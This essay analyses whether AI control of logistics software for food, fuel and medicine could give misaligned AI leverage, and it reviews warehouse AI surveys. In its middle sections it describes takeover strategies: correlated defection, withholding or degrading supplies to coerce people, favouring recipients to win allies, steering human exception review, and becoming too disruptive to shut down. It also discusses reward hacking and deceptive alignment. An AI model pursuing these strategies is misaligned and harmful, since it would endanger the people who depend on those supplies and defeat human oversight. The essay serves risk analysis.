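# AI control of logistics and supply chains as a source of slow but broad leverage

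## What logistics software decides between supplier and shelf

Logistics is the work of storing goods and moving them from where they are made to the people who use them. A supply chain is the line of organisations a product passes through on the way, typically a factory, a distribution warehouse, a haulier, and a shop, pharmacy or filling station. Each of them makes the same daily decisions, such as how much to order, where to keep it, who or what fetches it and which vehicle carries it. Companies computerised much of this arithmetic decades ago. Some now also use AI systems to make choices that used to be made by planners and dispatchers (the people who assign loads to drivers and handle problems on the road).

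If a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, ran the supply of food, fuel or medicine, it might gain leverage, the ability to make others comply, or to harm them, by controlling something they depend on. When one company's system fails, its competitors can often serve its customers, but they could not do so in a correlated defection, in which many AI systems in different organisations turn against their users at about the same time. There is no known case of logistics software turning against its users. How much leverage such software could have depends on which decisions it controls and where a person still approves the order or handles the goods.

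### The decisions behind one carton

A carton of twelve tins of tomatoes travels from factory to shop, but the decisions about it start at the shop, with a forecast of how many tins customers will buy. Planning software makes this forecast from past sales. In SupplyChainBrain's interview *AI Allows Walmart to 'Even Anticipate' Changes in Supply Chain*, Walmart describes the traditional version as a 52-week plan that starts from the previous year's purchases and adjusts for factors like weather and demographics. A planner adds what the sales history lacks, such as a coming promotion, and revises the plan when an unforeseen event disrupts it.

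The next step is replenishment, which means deciding how much of each item to reorder, when and from whom. Software calculates the quantity, while people choose the suppliers, agree prices and decide how often the company can tolerate running out. But *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company Pactum AI automates many smaller supplier negotiations for firms like Walmart.

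When the carton reaches the distribution warehouse, the warehouse management system records the stock, chooses a shelf for it and assigns tasks to workers and robots. It also groups several customers' orders into one collecting trip and plots the route through the aisles. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues, 2025), an encyclopedic review of the field, distinguishes warehouses where people walk to the goods from those where machines bring the goods to people at fixed stations. In one well-known version of the second kind, a robot drives under a rack, lifts it and carries it to the worker. Many online retailers also scatter single items of the same product across the building, so that the products in any one order are probably close together somewhere. This saves walking, but nobody can remember where everything is, so the staff would have to search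 for items without the database.

A transport management system then assigns the carton to a vehicle and plans the vehicle's route. Walmart says its algorithms fill trucks as full as possible and choose pickup and drop-off points that cut the miles driven. A dispatcher deals with problems such as a sick driver or a closed dock. The people who carry out the plan often work for outside carriers. Petropoulos and colleagues count more than 500,000 road carriers in Europe, 99 per cent of which have fewer than 50 employees.

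When a worker shelves twelve tins, the shop's stock record goes up by twelve. The record is often wrong because theft, damage and misplaced goods leave what retailers call phantom inventory, stock that exists only in the computer. Replenishment software reorders from the record, so a shelf can stay empty with no delivery on the way until someone counts the stock.

The last decision is what to do when something goes wrong, and software now plays a part in this too. Garland (2026) reports that Walmart uses AI to work out how to reroute or position stock before severe weather. According to Walmart (2025), a system in Mexico City called Self-Healing Inventory detects overstocks and automatically sends the goods to stores that need them, which the company says has saved it more than $55 million.

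### How software turns a forecast into an order

A standard way to calculate a replenishment order is the order-up-to rule. The software keeps a target level for each product and regularly orders whatever is missing:

order = target level − stock on hand − stock on order + unfilled orders

To decide how much to order, the software typically takes a target stock level, subtracts stock on hand and stock on order, and adds unfilled orders. Stock on order is what the supplier has yet to deliver, and unfilled orders are goods the warehouse owes its own customers. If the result is negative, the software orders nothing.

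The target comes from the forecast. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, a software package for simulating supply chains, sets it as

target = (L + 1) × m + z × s × √(L + 1)

where L is the delivery delay in days (for a warehouse that orders daily), m the forecast daily demand, s the standard deviation of that demand (roughly, how far a typical day strays from the forecast) and z a safety factor. The first term covers expected demand until the next order can arrive. The second is buffer stock, which keeps supply going when demand runs high. The safety factor grows with the cost of running out relative to the cost of holding stock.

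Suppose a warehouse expects to ship 100 cartons of tomatoes a day, with a standard deviation of 30, and the factory takes three days to deliver. If being a carton short costs four times as much as holding one too many, the stock should suffice four times out of five, which makes z about 0.84. The target is then 4 × 100 + 0.84 × 30 × 2, or about 450 cartons. If the warehouse is empty one morning, with 320 cartons on the road and 30 owed to its shops, it orders 450 − 0 − 320 + 30 = 160 cartons.

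Petropoulos and colleagues note that the rule minimises the combined cost of holding stock and of late deliveries, provided that placing an order costs nothing extra. It suits a warehouse better than a shop, because shoppers who find an empty shelf tend to buy something else or leave, and the shop never learns how much they would have bought.

Planners can't review every such order when a warehouse holds thousands of products, so companies sort products into classes, usually by sales value, and focus on the top class. Fewer companies also consider how critical an item is, so a cheap product that people badly need may get little human scrutiny. Controlling the forecast and the safety factor for such a product effectively means controlling how much of it is in stock.

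### Just-in-time

Just-in-time means holding little stock and relying on frequent deliveries timed to need. The method comes from Toyota's production system. In the tomato example, cutting the delivery delay from three days to one lowers the target from 450 cartons to about 236. The company ties up less money, rents less space and risks less spoilage. But if the factory stopped after filling the latest order, the cartons in the warehouse and on the road would last a little over two days instead of four and a half. (This measure, the time a stock lasts if nothing more arrives, is its days of cover.)

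In *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2022) found that American firms that adopted just-in-time had higher and steadier sales but were more sensitive to natural disasters. His model of the whole economy implied that just-in-time raises the value of firms by 1.3 per cent and makes the fall in output after an unexpected shock roughly 15 per cent deeper. A later draft (Ortiz, 2023) used the economy of the 1970s and 1980s as its comparison and put the gain at 8.8 per cent of profits in normal times. The two drafts measure different things and their estimates depend on the modelling, but in both, just-in-time brings a gain in calm periods and a loss in bad ones.

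According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, American inventories recovered after the 1990s as manufacturers held more stock to guard against slow, unpredictable shipping from abroad. In *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics*, Dunn and Leibovici (2023) found that firms were holding high stocks of production inputs and concluded that they appeared to be prioritizing resilience over just-in-time.

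### The bullwhip effect

Orders tend to swing more and more widely as they pass from shop to wholesaler to factory. This is the bullwhip effect, and the usual measure is a ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of the orders a stage places ÷ variance of the orders it receives

A stage in the supply chain adds to the swings in demand when its orders have a higher variance (average squared distance from the mean) than the demand it receives, so that the ratio of the two variances is above 1. For one British dairy product, Petropoulos and colleagues give a ratio of 7.68 between the variance of production orders and that of the retailer's demand. The ratios multiply along the chain because each stage's orders are the next stage's demand. In Arief's illustration, four stages that each triple the variance raise it 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

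Delays cause much of this. Under the order-up-to rule, a warehouse replaces the demand it has just met and adds any change in its target, which covers several days of demand. Suppose the tomato warehouse forecasts from the average of the last ten days. One day the shops take 200 cartons instead of 100, so the forecast rises from 100 to 110. The target covers four days, so it rises by 40 if the buffer stays the same, and the warehouse orders 240. Ten days later the unusual day drops out of the average, the target falls by 40 and the order is 60. A single day of 100 extra cartons has given the factory one order 140 above normal and another 40 below. If delivery had taken one day instead of three, the target would have covered two days and the peak order would have been 220.

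The same arithmetic gives the general formula that Arief takes from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. With a forecast averaged over p days, the ratio is at least

1 + 2(L + 1)/p + 2(L + 1)²/p²

which is 2.12 for the three-day delay and 1.48 for the one-day delay. Uncertain delays make matters worse, because the warehouse has to forecast them too. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (2014) warns of a dramatic rise in order variance when the estimate of the delay is crude.

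These results depend on the forecasting method and the demand pattern. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that if each day's demand is independent of the last and the forecast is the best possible, the rule passes orders along unchanged, with a ratio of 1. For some demand patterns, a longer delay reduces the swings.

People add their own errors. In the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and only the retailer knows what customers buy. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many players forget the beer already on its way to them. A tomato buyer who forgot the 320 cartons on the road would order 480 instead of 160. When AI agents play the game, repeated runs with identical demand also diverge, an instability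 the paper calls agent bullwhip. Wide swings are normal even in a chain where everything works, so a strange order is weak evidence that a system is misbehaving.

### Kinds of software and degrees of autonomy

Companies use the word "AI" for very different programs. In optimisation software, people write both the objective and the formula or search procedure for reaching it. Examples include the order-up-to rule and a route planner that minimises miles. Such software goes wrong when its data or settings are wrong.

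Machine-learning forecasts replace the simple average of past sales with patterns that a program finds in large sets of records. The forecast is still a number that an ordering rule uses, and making it more accurate does not always lower stock costs. Arief cites work by Ban and Rudin in which machine learning improved accuracy by 20 per cent but left stock costs the same or higher when running out cost far more than holding stock.

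AI agents built on language models are newer. An agent connects a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to other software so that it can carry out tasks. A manager can give it a goal in ordinary words. Trumpler and colleagues describe agents that interpret the goal, break it into tasks, start actions and revise the plan as conditions change. An agent need not replace the older programs, because it can choose their inputs and run them. According to Long and colleagues, most uses of language models in supply chains have so far involved a single model doing a single job, such as forecasting.

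How much a program may do without a person is separate from how sophisticated it is. A program that only advises would propose the 160 cartons and wait for a planner to approve them. One that acts within limits would place the order itself unless it exceeded, say, twice the usual amount, while people watch and can step in. This is called human-on-the-loop oversight. Walmart told Supply Chain Dive that its systems correct stock problems "without requiring constant manual intervention," which seems to describe this kind of arrangement. A program that acts alone has neither an approval step nor a person watching. A plain reorder formula can act alone, while a sophisticated language model may only draft an email for a buyer.

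Trumpler and colleagues also separate authority, meaning the decisions a system is permitted to make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. A planner who approves every proposal without reading it still has the authority but has given up most of the control. Their framework scores autonomy task by task because they find fixed classes too coarse, but to show how responsibility shifts from people to agents they use a five-level scale adapted from earlier frameworks. At the lowest level the system only executes tasks that people have designed. Higher up it forms the tasks itself, then breaks the goal into parts, and finally interprets what the goal means. At every level the goal still belongs to a person. That would no longer be true with a misaligned AI, and the remaining protection would be the limits on what the system can do and the people able to notice and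 overrule it. Those limits may loosen. Walmart writes that many of its generative-AI tools have already become assistive agents and are "on a clear path toward greater autonomy".

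## The argument that control of logistics would give AI leverage

In the best-known story of an AI takeover, one very capable system outwits its makers and seizes power quickly. A slower story starts from ordinary business decisions. Companies give AI more and more work because it pays, until people depend on systems they can no longer do without. Applied to food, fuel and medicine, the slower story becomes an argument with five premises:

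1. Companies hand logistics decisions to AI because it works more cheaply or better than people, and their competitors have to follow.
2. They let go of the people who used to make those decisions and stop maintaining manual methods.
3. The AI systems in different companies run on a few shared underlying models.
4. Those models defect together.
5. Stocks run out before people can replace the systems.

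If all five premises are true, the AI systems could do great harm by withholding supplies, or could demand something in return for restoring them. The conclusion is much less certain than any one premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. If each premise had a 50 per cent chance, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

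### Where the premises come from

Three works make the general form of the argument. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together. AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how automated systems might fail at the same time, once people could no longer recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence step by step without any AI system plotting against them.

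All three works are about the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to logistics when they list supply chain optimisation among the decisions that AI may come to make better and faster than people. None of the works contains an argument for the premises about shared models in logistics and about stocks running out, which extend the argument to food, fuel and medicine.

Competition would probably push companies to hand the work over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control, possibly until they can't compete at all. A wholesaler whose planners check every order would lose business to a rival whose software replans everything overnight. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which management software spreads through nearly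 every industry this way. Critch argues that the process doesn't depend on who takes which step. If one company held back, another would take its place, so restraint by a single firm would change little.

The same incentives lead to a loss of manual skill, which may begin while the software still does the job badly. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Once AI looks likely to take over a task, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it. A haulier that expects to replace its dispatchers in five years, for example, has little reason to train new ones today. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect this effect but do not measure it, and some firms may keep experienced staff because they distrust the software.

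The nearest support for the premise about shared models is Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies of an AI could exist. In a simplified illustration, he supposes that training a system able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. If training takes so much more computation than running a copy, many companies will probably rent copies of a few models instead of each building their own. But the estimate doesn't cover how hauliers or grocers choose their software, and two copies of one model may behave differently if companies give them different data, instructions and permissions.

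### How systems might defect together

Christiano's 2019 post gives the fullest account of why many systems might fail at once. Developers train AI by searching for programs that perform well. A program that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, because doing so would get it more work and trust. Testing for good behaviour could therefore favour programs that are good at appearing to behave well. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often such programs would arise.

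In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems are useful at first. Some misbehave openly, and people correct or remove them. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act. Eventually the economy depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems stand to gain more by controlling what is left after a collapse than by continuing to cooperate.

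He expects the collapse to come at a time of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to a local shock. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which takes other systems further from the conditions they were trained on, and those fail too. Failures could spread this way through a supply chain because each stage's orders are the next stage's demand. If a storm closed a port and several companies' ordering systems responded by placing strange orders, their suppliers' systems would treat those orders as real demand.

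A cascade like this could empty a city's shops without giving any AI the power to make people comply. To coerce people, a system has to be able to restore supplies to those who give in, and people have to believe that it would. So "defect together" can mean either a shared breakdown or a shared plan, and only a shared plan would support a threat.

The evidence for a shared plan is thinner. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate against humanity, and leaves why they would to later posts. Kulveit and colleagues say that their scenario needs no coordinated power-seeking, so their paper supports the premises about adoption and lost skills but not the one about defection. In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) suggests two ways that many systems might turn against people. One is reward hacking, in which an AI learns to earn good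 ratings by corrupting the way people measure its work. At the extreme, the surest way to keep good ratings is to prevent people from ever correcting them. The other is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while holding other goals.

Christiano calls both possibilities plausible and thinks that clear experimental evidence would probably come first if they are real. In the comments on the 2019 post, he gave as his median outcome that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Experiments with AI agents that manage stock can begin to test whether today's models act together at all.

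### What leverage consists of

How much power the AI systems would gain depends on reach, speed, depth of harm and time to replacement. Reach is the share of people whose supplies depend on systems that would defect together. Speed is how soon those people would feel the effects, and depth of harm is how badly off they could become. Time to replacement is how long people would need to get supplies moving by other means.

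An AI's leverage grows faster than the share of supply it controls. Suppose four grocery chains each supply a quarter of a town. If one stops, the other three must each sell a third more than usual, which they might manage for a while. If two stop, the remaining two must double their sales, and if three stop, the last must quadruple them. At some point the remaining chains can't make up the difference, and the town runs short of food.

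Speed and time to replacement matter only in relation to each other. When supply stops completely,

days without supply = time to replacement + delivery delay − days of cover

with a negative result meaning no gap at all. The tomato warehouse had about four and a half days of cover, counting the cartons on the road, and new cartons took three days to arrive. If people needed ten days to get the factory shipping again, the warehouse would stand empty for 10 + 3 − 4.5 = 8.5 days. To avoid any gap, they would have to restart shipments within a day and a half. Days of cover therefore overstate the time people have to act, and the longer the delivery takes, the greater the overstatement. (The formula assumes that people go on buying at the usual rate, when they might ration themselves or hoard.)

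Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break down the risk from automation in a similar way:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that a system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Severity includes the reach and depth of harm. Speed and time to replacement affect whether a failure causes harm, since customers go without only if stocks run out before a replacement is available. The chance of failure is not part of leverage, because an AI could have enormous leverage and never use it. The formula suits accidents better than deliberate action by an opponent. A misaligned AI could choose a moment when stocks were low, so calculations from average stocks would understate the danger.

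Failures in logistics affect people more slowly than failures in other services they depend on. A power cut immediately stops tills, petrol pumps and refrigerators that have no battery or generator. If card payments fail, shops can take cash or write down what customers owe, so serious trouble would probably take hours or days to build up. If deliveries stop, most customers notice nothing on the first morning because the shelves are still full, and shortages then appear product by product over days, weeks or months. Recovery is slow too, because a restarted factory has to refill the lorries, the warehouse and the shelves before customers see much difference, whereas lights come on as soon as the power returns. The services also depend on each other, since warehouses need electricity and some power stations need fuel deliveries.

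Losing some products does far more harm than losing others. People can do without tinned tomatoes for a year, but a person with type 1 diabetes can't go long without insulin. During Christiano's 2023 talk, an audience member said that losing the power grid would already kill a large fraction of humanity, and Christiano thought this plausible. He was asking how much harm AI systems in particular could do. He thought people would probably have been all right if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned hostile at the time of the talk, but he expected that to change as AI became more sophisticated and took on more of the work.

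### Four uses of control

The simplest way for an AI to use this leverage is to stop issuing orders, routes and picking lists. People would soon notice and start building a replacement, so stopping would use up the leverage. Threatening to stop might achieve more, but people who believed the threat would add stock and train dispatchers, which would weaken the next threat.

Favouring some recipients over others would be harder to oppose. Whenever goods are short, some recipients have to come first, so an unfair priority rule might look routine. Those who received more than their share would have a reason to defend the system. Karnofsky lists threats and promises of good treatment among the ways that AI systems could recruit human allies, and reliable deliveries would be a concrete promise. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the automated companies without a civil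 war against both the companies and the citizens who depend on them.

If an AI gradually degraded a supply chain, deliveries would come a little later and buffer stocks would shrink a little, and each lapse would have an innocent explanation. Such lapses are common in real supply chains, where orders fluctuate even when everything works and stock records are often wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar general risk, in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. Degradation gives an AI little bargaining power by itself, because it comes with no demand that anyone could meet. It would mainly help a misaligned AI prepare for a later stoppage, which would cause harm sooner if stocks were already low.

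Shutting down an AI could also become too disruptive, even if the AI did nothing hostile. In Critch's story, people eventually agree that the automated companies work against their long-term interests, but by then the companies' facilities are too pervasive, well defended and "intertwined with our basic needs" to stop. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees and then wanting to undo it. People would have no alternative to go back to, and the employees, who don't want the change, could prevent it.

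This kind of leverage exists whenever going without the system for a while would be worse than keeping one that serves people badly, even if models don't defect together. Companies already face a mild version of this with conventional software. A firm that can't quickly replace its warehouse management system has to put up with its faults, which gives the vendor leverage. An AI would gain leverage of its own only if it pursued goals that its vendor couldn't correct.

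### Objections and replies

A sceptic can accept most of the argument and still object that slowness gives people time to respond. If food runs out over three weeks, people have three weeks to call suppliers, ration what is left, have soldiers drive lorries and bring back retired dispatchers. They only have to move enough flour, diesel and insulin to prevent deaths, which is a much smaller job than matching the old system's efficiency or range of goods. Empty shelves are also much easier to notice than most software faults.

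This works well against an open stoppage but badly against gradual degradation, when people may not know they are running out of time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts they would suffice, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. The delivery delay also uses up part of the time a stock seems to provide. The remaining time depends on how long food, fuel and medicine stocks last and on whether human dispatchers could take over.

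*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that these scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption looks doubtful in logistics. If one vendor's AI left shops half empty for a month, its customers would have good reason to drop it and regulators would have good reason to step in, perhaps long before the whole economy depended on it. Kulveit and colleagues explain that such resistance might fail because companies can use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and because competitors displace those who hold back. But this explanation is more convincing for a loss of control that few people notice than for one that empties shelves.

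The AI's leverage would also depend on drivers and warehouse workers obeying its orders. In European road haulage, hundreds of thousands of small firms do much of the physical work. If an AI refused to send a driver to a pharmacy, the pharmacist could ring the driver. If a route made no sense, the driver could ignore it. On this view, the AI controls the coordination of willing people, who can coordinate in other ways.

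Workers often can't tell a bad instruction from a good one, which weakens the objection that they could disobey. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated systems even when other information contradicts them. A driver who sees one delivery can't know that the whole region's deliveries are going to the wrong places. In a warehouse that scatters its stock, workers would struggle to find anything without the database, however willing they were. But automation bias depends on trust, so it should fade once everyone knows that the system is hostile. It would help an AI to degrade supplies quietly or favour some recipients, but would help much less if the AI was openly making threats. Robots would weaken the objection further. In the world that Christiano described in 2023, AI systems design and run the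 warehouses and operate the robots, so there may be no workers there to disobey.

Rivalry between firms is another obstacle. Grocers, hauliers and drug wholesalers can buy from different vendors, and if one firm stops delivering, its competitors have a strong incentive to take its customers. The AI systems' owners also don't trust each other, and they will probably use other AI systems to monitor the ones running their logistics. If the systems used some channel to arrange a joint defection, an overseer might read it or use it to pose as a conspirator. Coordinating in secret across thousands of companies is hard for people, and it is not clear why it would be easy for AI systems whose owners are trying to prevent it.

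Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. That may be true, but it assumes what the sceptic disputes.

A better reply is that rival suppliers' systems may fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of layered protections against unsafe AI depends on how far the layers fail for separate reasons, and the same reasoning applies to suppliers. If three suppliers each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of each other, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. If one flaw in a shared model caused every failure, the chance would be one in a hundred. A buyer can learn little about which case applies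 from the brand names on the software. Shared flaws could cause a breakdown even if the systems never communicated, though it is less clear that they could produce a coordinated threat.

A commenter on *What failure looks like* compares a correlated AI failure to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. The commenter says the world might not recover from that, but that it is unlikely unless the leaders have some strong way to commit to it together. Another replies that many military commanders seized power in China's warlord era without especially strong coordination. That example is better evidence for a simultaneous defection than for a united one, because the warlords fought one another. AI systems that each controlled part of the food supply would also have reasons to undercut each other.

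AI also depends on deliveries. Data centres use electricity continuously, power stations need fuel or maintenance, and broken equipment needs spare parts and technicians, who need food. An AI that stopped the lorries would cut off its own supplies, and people could deliberately withhold its power. Each side can therefore threaten the other until AI systems have robots that can mine, build, transport and repair the very long list of things they would need to survive without people.

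Karnofsky thinks that a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a very large population of AI systems. A computer chip may also work for years without a replacement, while people need food every day. A power cut would affect AI systems sooner than people, because a data centre stops once its batteries and generators give out, while a household can usually get by for longer. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have good reason not to cut off all supplies at once. It could still favour some recipients and keep its own power stations and repair crews near the top of the list.

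Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that an AI able to coordinate this well would have faster options. Karnofsky's list of what a large population of AI systems could do includes breaking into computer systems worldwide and developing advanced weapons. Systems that could plan in secret across thousands of companies could probably do some of that too. For them, a method that takes weeks to hurt anyone and gives people time to prepare looks like a poor choice, and defending the food supply would do little to help against them.

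The exchange under Christiano's 2019 post contains a partial reply. Carl Shulman, another commenter, argued that the scenario ends with AI controlling military force, and that descriptions of it should say so. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the sudden version, but he expected failure to come soon after it became possible, and thought there were easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. Logistics might offer one of these, because companies would hand over control themselves, so the AI wouldn't have to break into anything. This reply applies only to AI systems that are capable enough to act together but not yet capable enough to do something faster, and nobody knows how long that stage would last or whether it would occur at all. Leverage from being too disruptive to shut down doesn't depend on such a stage. It could protect a system that has no plan against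 anyone, or give a system with quicker means more time to prepare them.

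## Surveys and company records of how much AI decides today

The first of the five premises is the easiest to check, because companies advertise the AI they use and researchers ask managers how much they let it decide. Surveys find that anywhere from a seventh to nine tenths of firms use AI in some form, and most of that gap comes from who answered and what they counted as AI. Few of the surveys show which decisions AI makes without a person's approval, and those decisions matter more for leverage than how many firms use AI.

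### The MIT and Mecalux warehouse survey

The most detailed figures come from warehouses. In November 2026 Mecalux, which sells warehouse systems, and the Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries. According to the trade magazine MH&L, 56 per cent of organisations said they had AI agents in large-scale use or fully integrated into their operations.

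The agents most often acted without human approval when moving stock (51 per cent of agentic uses) or correcting data (42 per cent). Companies let them make commitments to customers in 22 per cent of uses and make financial decisions in 12 per cent. The most common kind of oversight was human-on-the-loop, in which a person monitors the agent and can step in.

These are percentages of the uses that companies already have for AI agents, so they exclude warehouses without agents. As a rough guide, if each firm with large-scale agents had only one use for them, agents would be moving stock without approval in about 29 per cent of the firms (51 per cent of 56 per cent). The percentages also don't measure how much of a firm's stock the agents handle.

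An inventory movement usually means shifting goods that the company already owns, such as bringing a pallet of tomatoes nearer the loading dock. Ordering more tomatoes from the factory commits money, so it probably belongs with the financial decisions, which agents may take alone in only about one use in eight. Placing orders would give an agent more leverage than moving stock, because it would control whether there is anything to deliver and not just how quickly it arrives. The 42 per cent figure for data corrections may matter more than it seems, because an agent that can change the stock record can affect what the company reorders without having authority to buy.

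Peachey (2026), in *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028*, reported that 57 per cent of organisations expect AI to handle more than a quarter of the day-to-day decisions in their warehouses on its own by 2028. The share is 70 per cent among firms that have fully integrated these technologies. The headline turns the share of firms that expect this into a forecast about decisions.

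The quarter is also hard to interpret because small decisions far outnumber large ones. Suppose a warehouse makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 9,900 assign workers or robots to fetch items and 100 concern what to buy. Software could make 99 per cent of the decisions there without making any of the purchasing decisions. Warehouse management systems have long assigned tasks automatically, so a manager who counts them as AI might think the company passed the quarter mark years ago.

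About three in four of the applications had been at their current stage of deployment for less than a year. Respondents reported at least a moderate improvement from 81 per cent of their agentic applications, but had measured and documented a significant gain in only 36 per cent. Many companies are evidently not waiting for proof that the tools work, which fits the claim that competition drives adoption.

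Another result bears on Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that firms that insist on oversight will lose out to firms that don't. Among companies with comprehensive, actively enforced rules for AI, 46 per cent reported significant, documented improvements from agents, against 23 per cent of the others. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for region, industry, budget and stage of deployment, but they warn that it doesn't prove the rules caused the gains. Companies that enforce rules may be better at documenting things, and the rules may cover matters such as data quality without requiring a planner to check each order. Still, there is no sign in this result that careful firms are falling behind so far.

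### The 2025 edition and the sponsor

The same partners ran a similar survey in 2025, with more than 2,000 respondents, also in 21 countries. The results they publicised mostly covered which technologies firms had bought and included no earlier figure to compare with the 51 per cent. Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce* reported that 61.7 per cent of companies had adopted inventory optimisation, 55.5 per cent route optimisation and 51.7 per cent demand forecasting. Matthias Winkenbach, who directs the MIT lab, described AI in warehouses as mostly software, with robots a smaller part. These programs can inform the decisions that keep shelves full, but a company that has adopted a forecasting tool may still have a planner approve every order.

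Where the two editions overlap, their results are similar on spending plans but not on jobs. The share of firms planning to spend more on AI rose only from 87 to 90 per cent. In 2025, 55.8 per cent of organisations reported a larger workforce, but in 2026 only 9 per cent reported increased headcount and 11 per cent reported a reduction. Such a large drop in one year is hard to believe. The later survey seems to have asked for the main effect of AI on staff, and 56 per cent chose a shift towards higher-value tasks. If changing the question can move the results that far, small differences between the editions mean little.

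The definition of AI is just as unclear. Mecalux (2025) announced in its press release that 60 per cent of warehouses already integrate AI, and that more than nine in ten use "some form of AI or advanced automation". MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, which houses the lab, left out advanced automation on its web page for the report, *State of AI in Warehousing*, where it describes nine in ten organisations as using "AI and machine learning". The 56.4 per cent of firms with automated picking include some with pick-to-light systems, which use a lamp to show the worker which shelf to reach for and which few people would call AI.

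*2025人工智能在仓储领域中的应用状况研究报告* (2025), MIT's report on AI in warehousing, covers hardly any small firms because it surveyed only companies with at least 100 employees. Nineteen per cent of respondents worked for companies with annual revenue above $1 billion and only 5 per cent for companies below $10 million.

Mecalux has an obvious interest in making automation look normal and profitable, and the MIT lab is not a neutral partner. MIT CTL (2026) announced in March that the two had built a simulator that recommends how much stock to keep in each warehouse, and Mecalux (2026) says Winkenbach's team is developing AI tools with its own experts. This doesn't show that anyone altered the results, but it makes those that are awkward for a seller, like the 12 per cent for financial decisions and the 36 per cent for documented gains, more believable than the flattering ones.

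### What transport managers would accept

Managers in transport sound more cautious. In August 2025 Indago, a research community of supply chain and logistics executives from manufacturers, retailers and distributors, asked its members how much autonomy they would be comfortable giving an AI agent in their transport operations. Talking Logistics' *Can We Really Trust and Control AI?* reports that nobody chose full autonomy. Sixty-five per cent preferred a semi-autonomous system in which people approve exceptions, and 35 per cent wanted people to evaluate each proposal before the system acted on it. One executive wanted a person to manage at least the exceptions for the next two years. Another was comfortable with AI only in non-critical areas.

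Talking Logistics doesn't give the number of respondents, and these percentages could come from a panel of 20 people (13 and 7) or one of 200. The members chose to join a research community, so they may not be typical.

Indago's results differ less from the warehouse survey's than they appear to. Indago asked what managers would be comfortable with, while MIT and Mecalux asked what companies already do. A manager who wants to approve only exceptions is willing to let the software handle everything else. If nine loads in ten are routine, the AI would assign those nine without anyone checking them first.

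The protection this gives depends on who defines an exception. If a person sets a fixed limit, such as a maximum cost per load, the AI can't get around it by persuasion, although a limit that catches very unusual decisions would let through a long run of slightly bad ones. If the AI itself judges which cases to pass on, the person sees only what the AI chooses to show. That would work well if the AI makes only honest mistakes, but badly if it is misaligned.

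Surveys by software vendors show a similar split between expecting autonomy and wanting it. Manhattan Associates, which sells supply chain software, surveyed 1,450 senior managers. Chain Store Age reported that 61 per cent expected fully autonomous AI agents within five years, but only 37 per cent had deeply integrated AI into their transport management systems. Trimble, another vendor, surveyed road carriers. Truck News reported that 31 per cent of them supported AI automation with minimal manual input. Carriers most often named calculating arrival times as a suitable job for an agent, a task that doesn't decide who gets the goods.

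Managers aren't contradicting themselves if they expect something they wouldn't choose, and pressure from competition would produce that pattern. But "within five years" is also an easy thing to say to a vendor, and 99 per cent of Manhattan Associates' own respondents reported or expected obstacles.

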